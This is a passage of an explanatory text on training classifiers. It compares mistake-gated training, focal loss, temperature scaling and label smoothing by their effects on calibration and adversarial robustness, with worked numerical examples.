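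*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) points out that some rare classes are easy to separate, while some fairly common ones remain vulnerable because they resemble others. Its method therefore periodically attacks a sample of the training data and adjusts the emphasis on each class by the model's errors on that class, rather than by rarity alone. Averaging errors over a whole class should also make the method less sensitive to a single wrong label than a rule based on individual mistakes.

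### Confidence after a barely right answer

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Pure mistake gating does not train the network to be well calibrated, because training on an example stops as soon as the correct class has the highest probability.

The confidence that remains depends largely on the last step. Suppose a gated logistic classifier is trained from zero weights on the earlier pair of examples, A = (1, 0) and B = (−0.01, −0.99), starting with A. With a learning rate of 1, it stops after one update and gives the correct label a probability of 62% for A and 50.1% for B. With a learning rate of 10, it stops at the same boundary, but the probabilities are 99.3% and 51.2%. The data and the predicted labels are the same in both runs, so the extra confidence on A comes only from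 the learning rate.

When labels are uncertain, gating discards information that ordinary training would keep. If an input has the positive label 90% of the time, average cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives that label a probability of 90%. The gated loss is zero for both labels at a score of exactly zero, so its average is lowest at a probability of 50%, whatever the true proportion. In practice, the score moves back and forth across zero.

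Focal loss is a milder way to reduce training on correct answers. It multiplies the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes and γ = 2, this reduces the size of the gradient for the correct class's score from 0.4 to 0.16 at p = 0.6, and from 0.1 to 0.003 at p = 0.9. The table gives the probability that minimises each loss on average for an uncertain input.

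| True frequency of the label | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | Pure gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 69% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 85% | 50% |

In theory, then, focal loss makes a network too cautious, but this can offset the overconfidence that cross-entropy often produces on new data. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that focal loss also rewards a more even spread of probability over the classes. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) found in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that focal loss produced much better calibrated networks than cross-entropy. Their best results came from adding temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant chosen on held-out data.

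Temperature scaling could also raise the low confidence of a gated network, but it can't restore differences that training has removed. If inputs with true frequencies of 60% and 99% both end up near a score of zero, dividing by a constant leaves them both there. Focal loss keeps them in the right order, so a later correction can use that order. Better calibration doesn't imply better accuracy, though. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, focal loss was less accurate than cross-entropy on the unbalanced species photographs.

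Label smoothing limits a network's confidence by changing the target. With ten classes, the correct class might have a target of 91% and each of the others 1%. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing the labels of only the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as removing those images did, with only a slight loss of ordinary accuracy. Smoothing the labels of only the easiest images reduced robustness. They therefore propose more smoothing for harder images, so that a network can learn from them without being trained towards full confidence in their labels.
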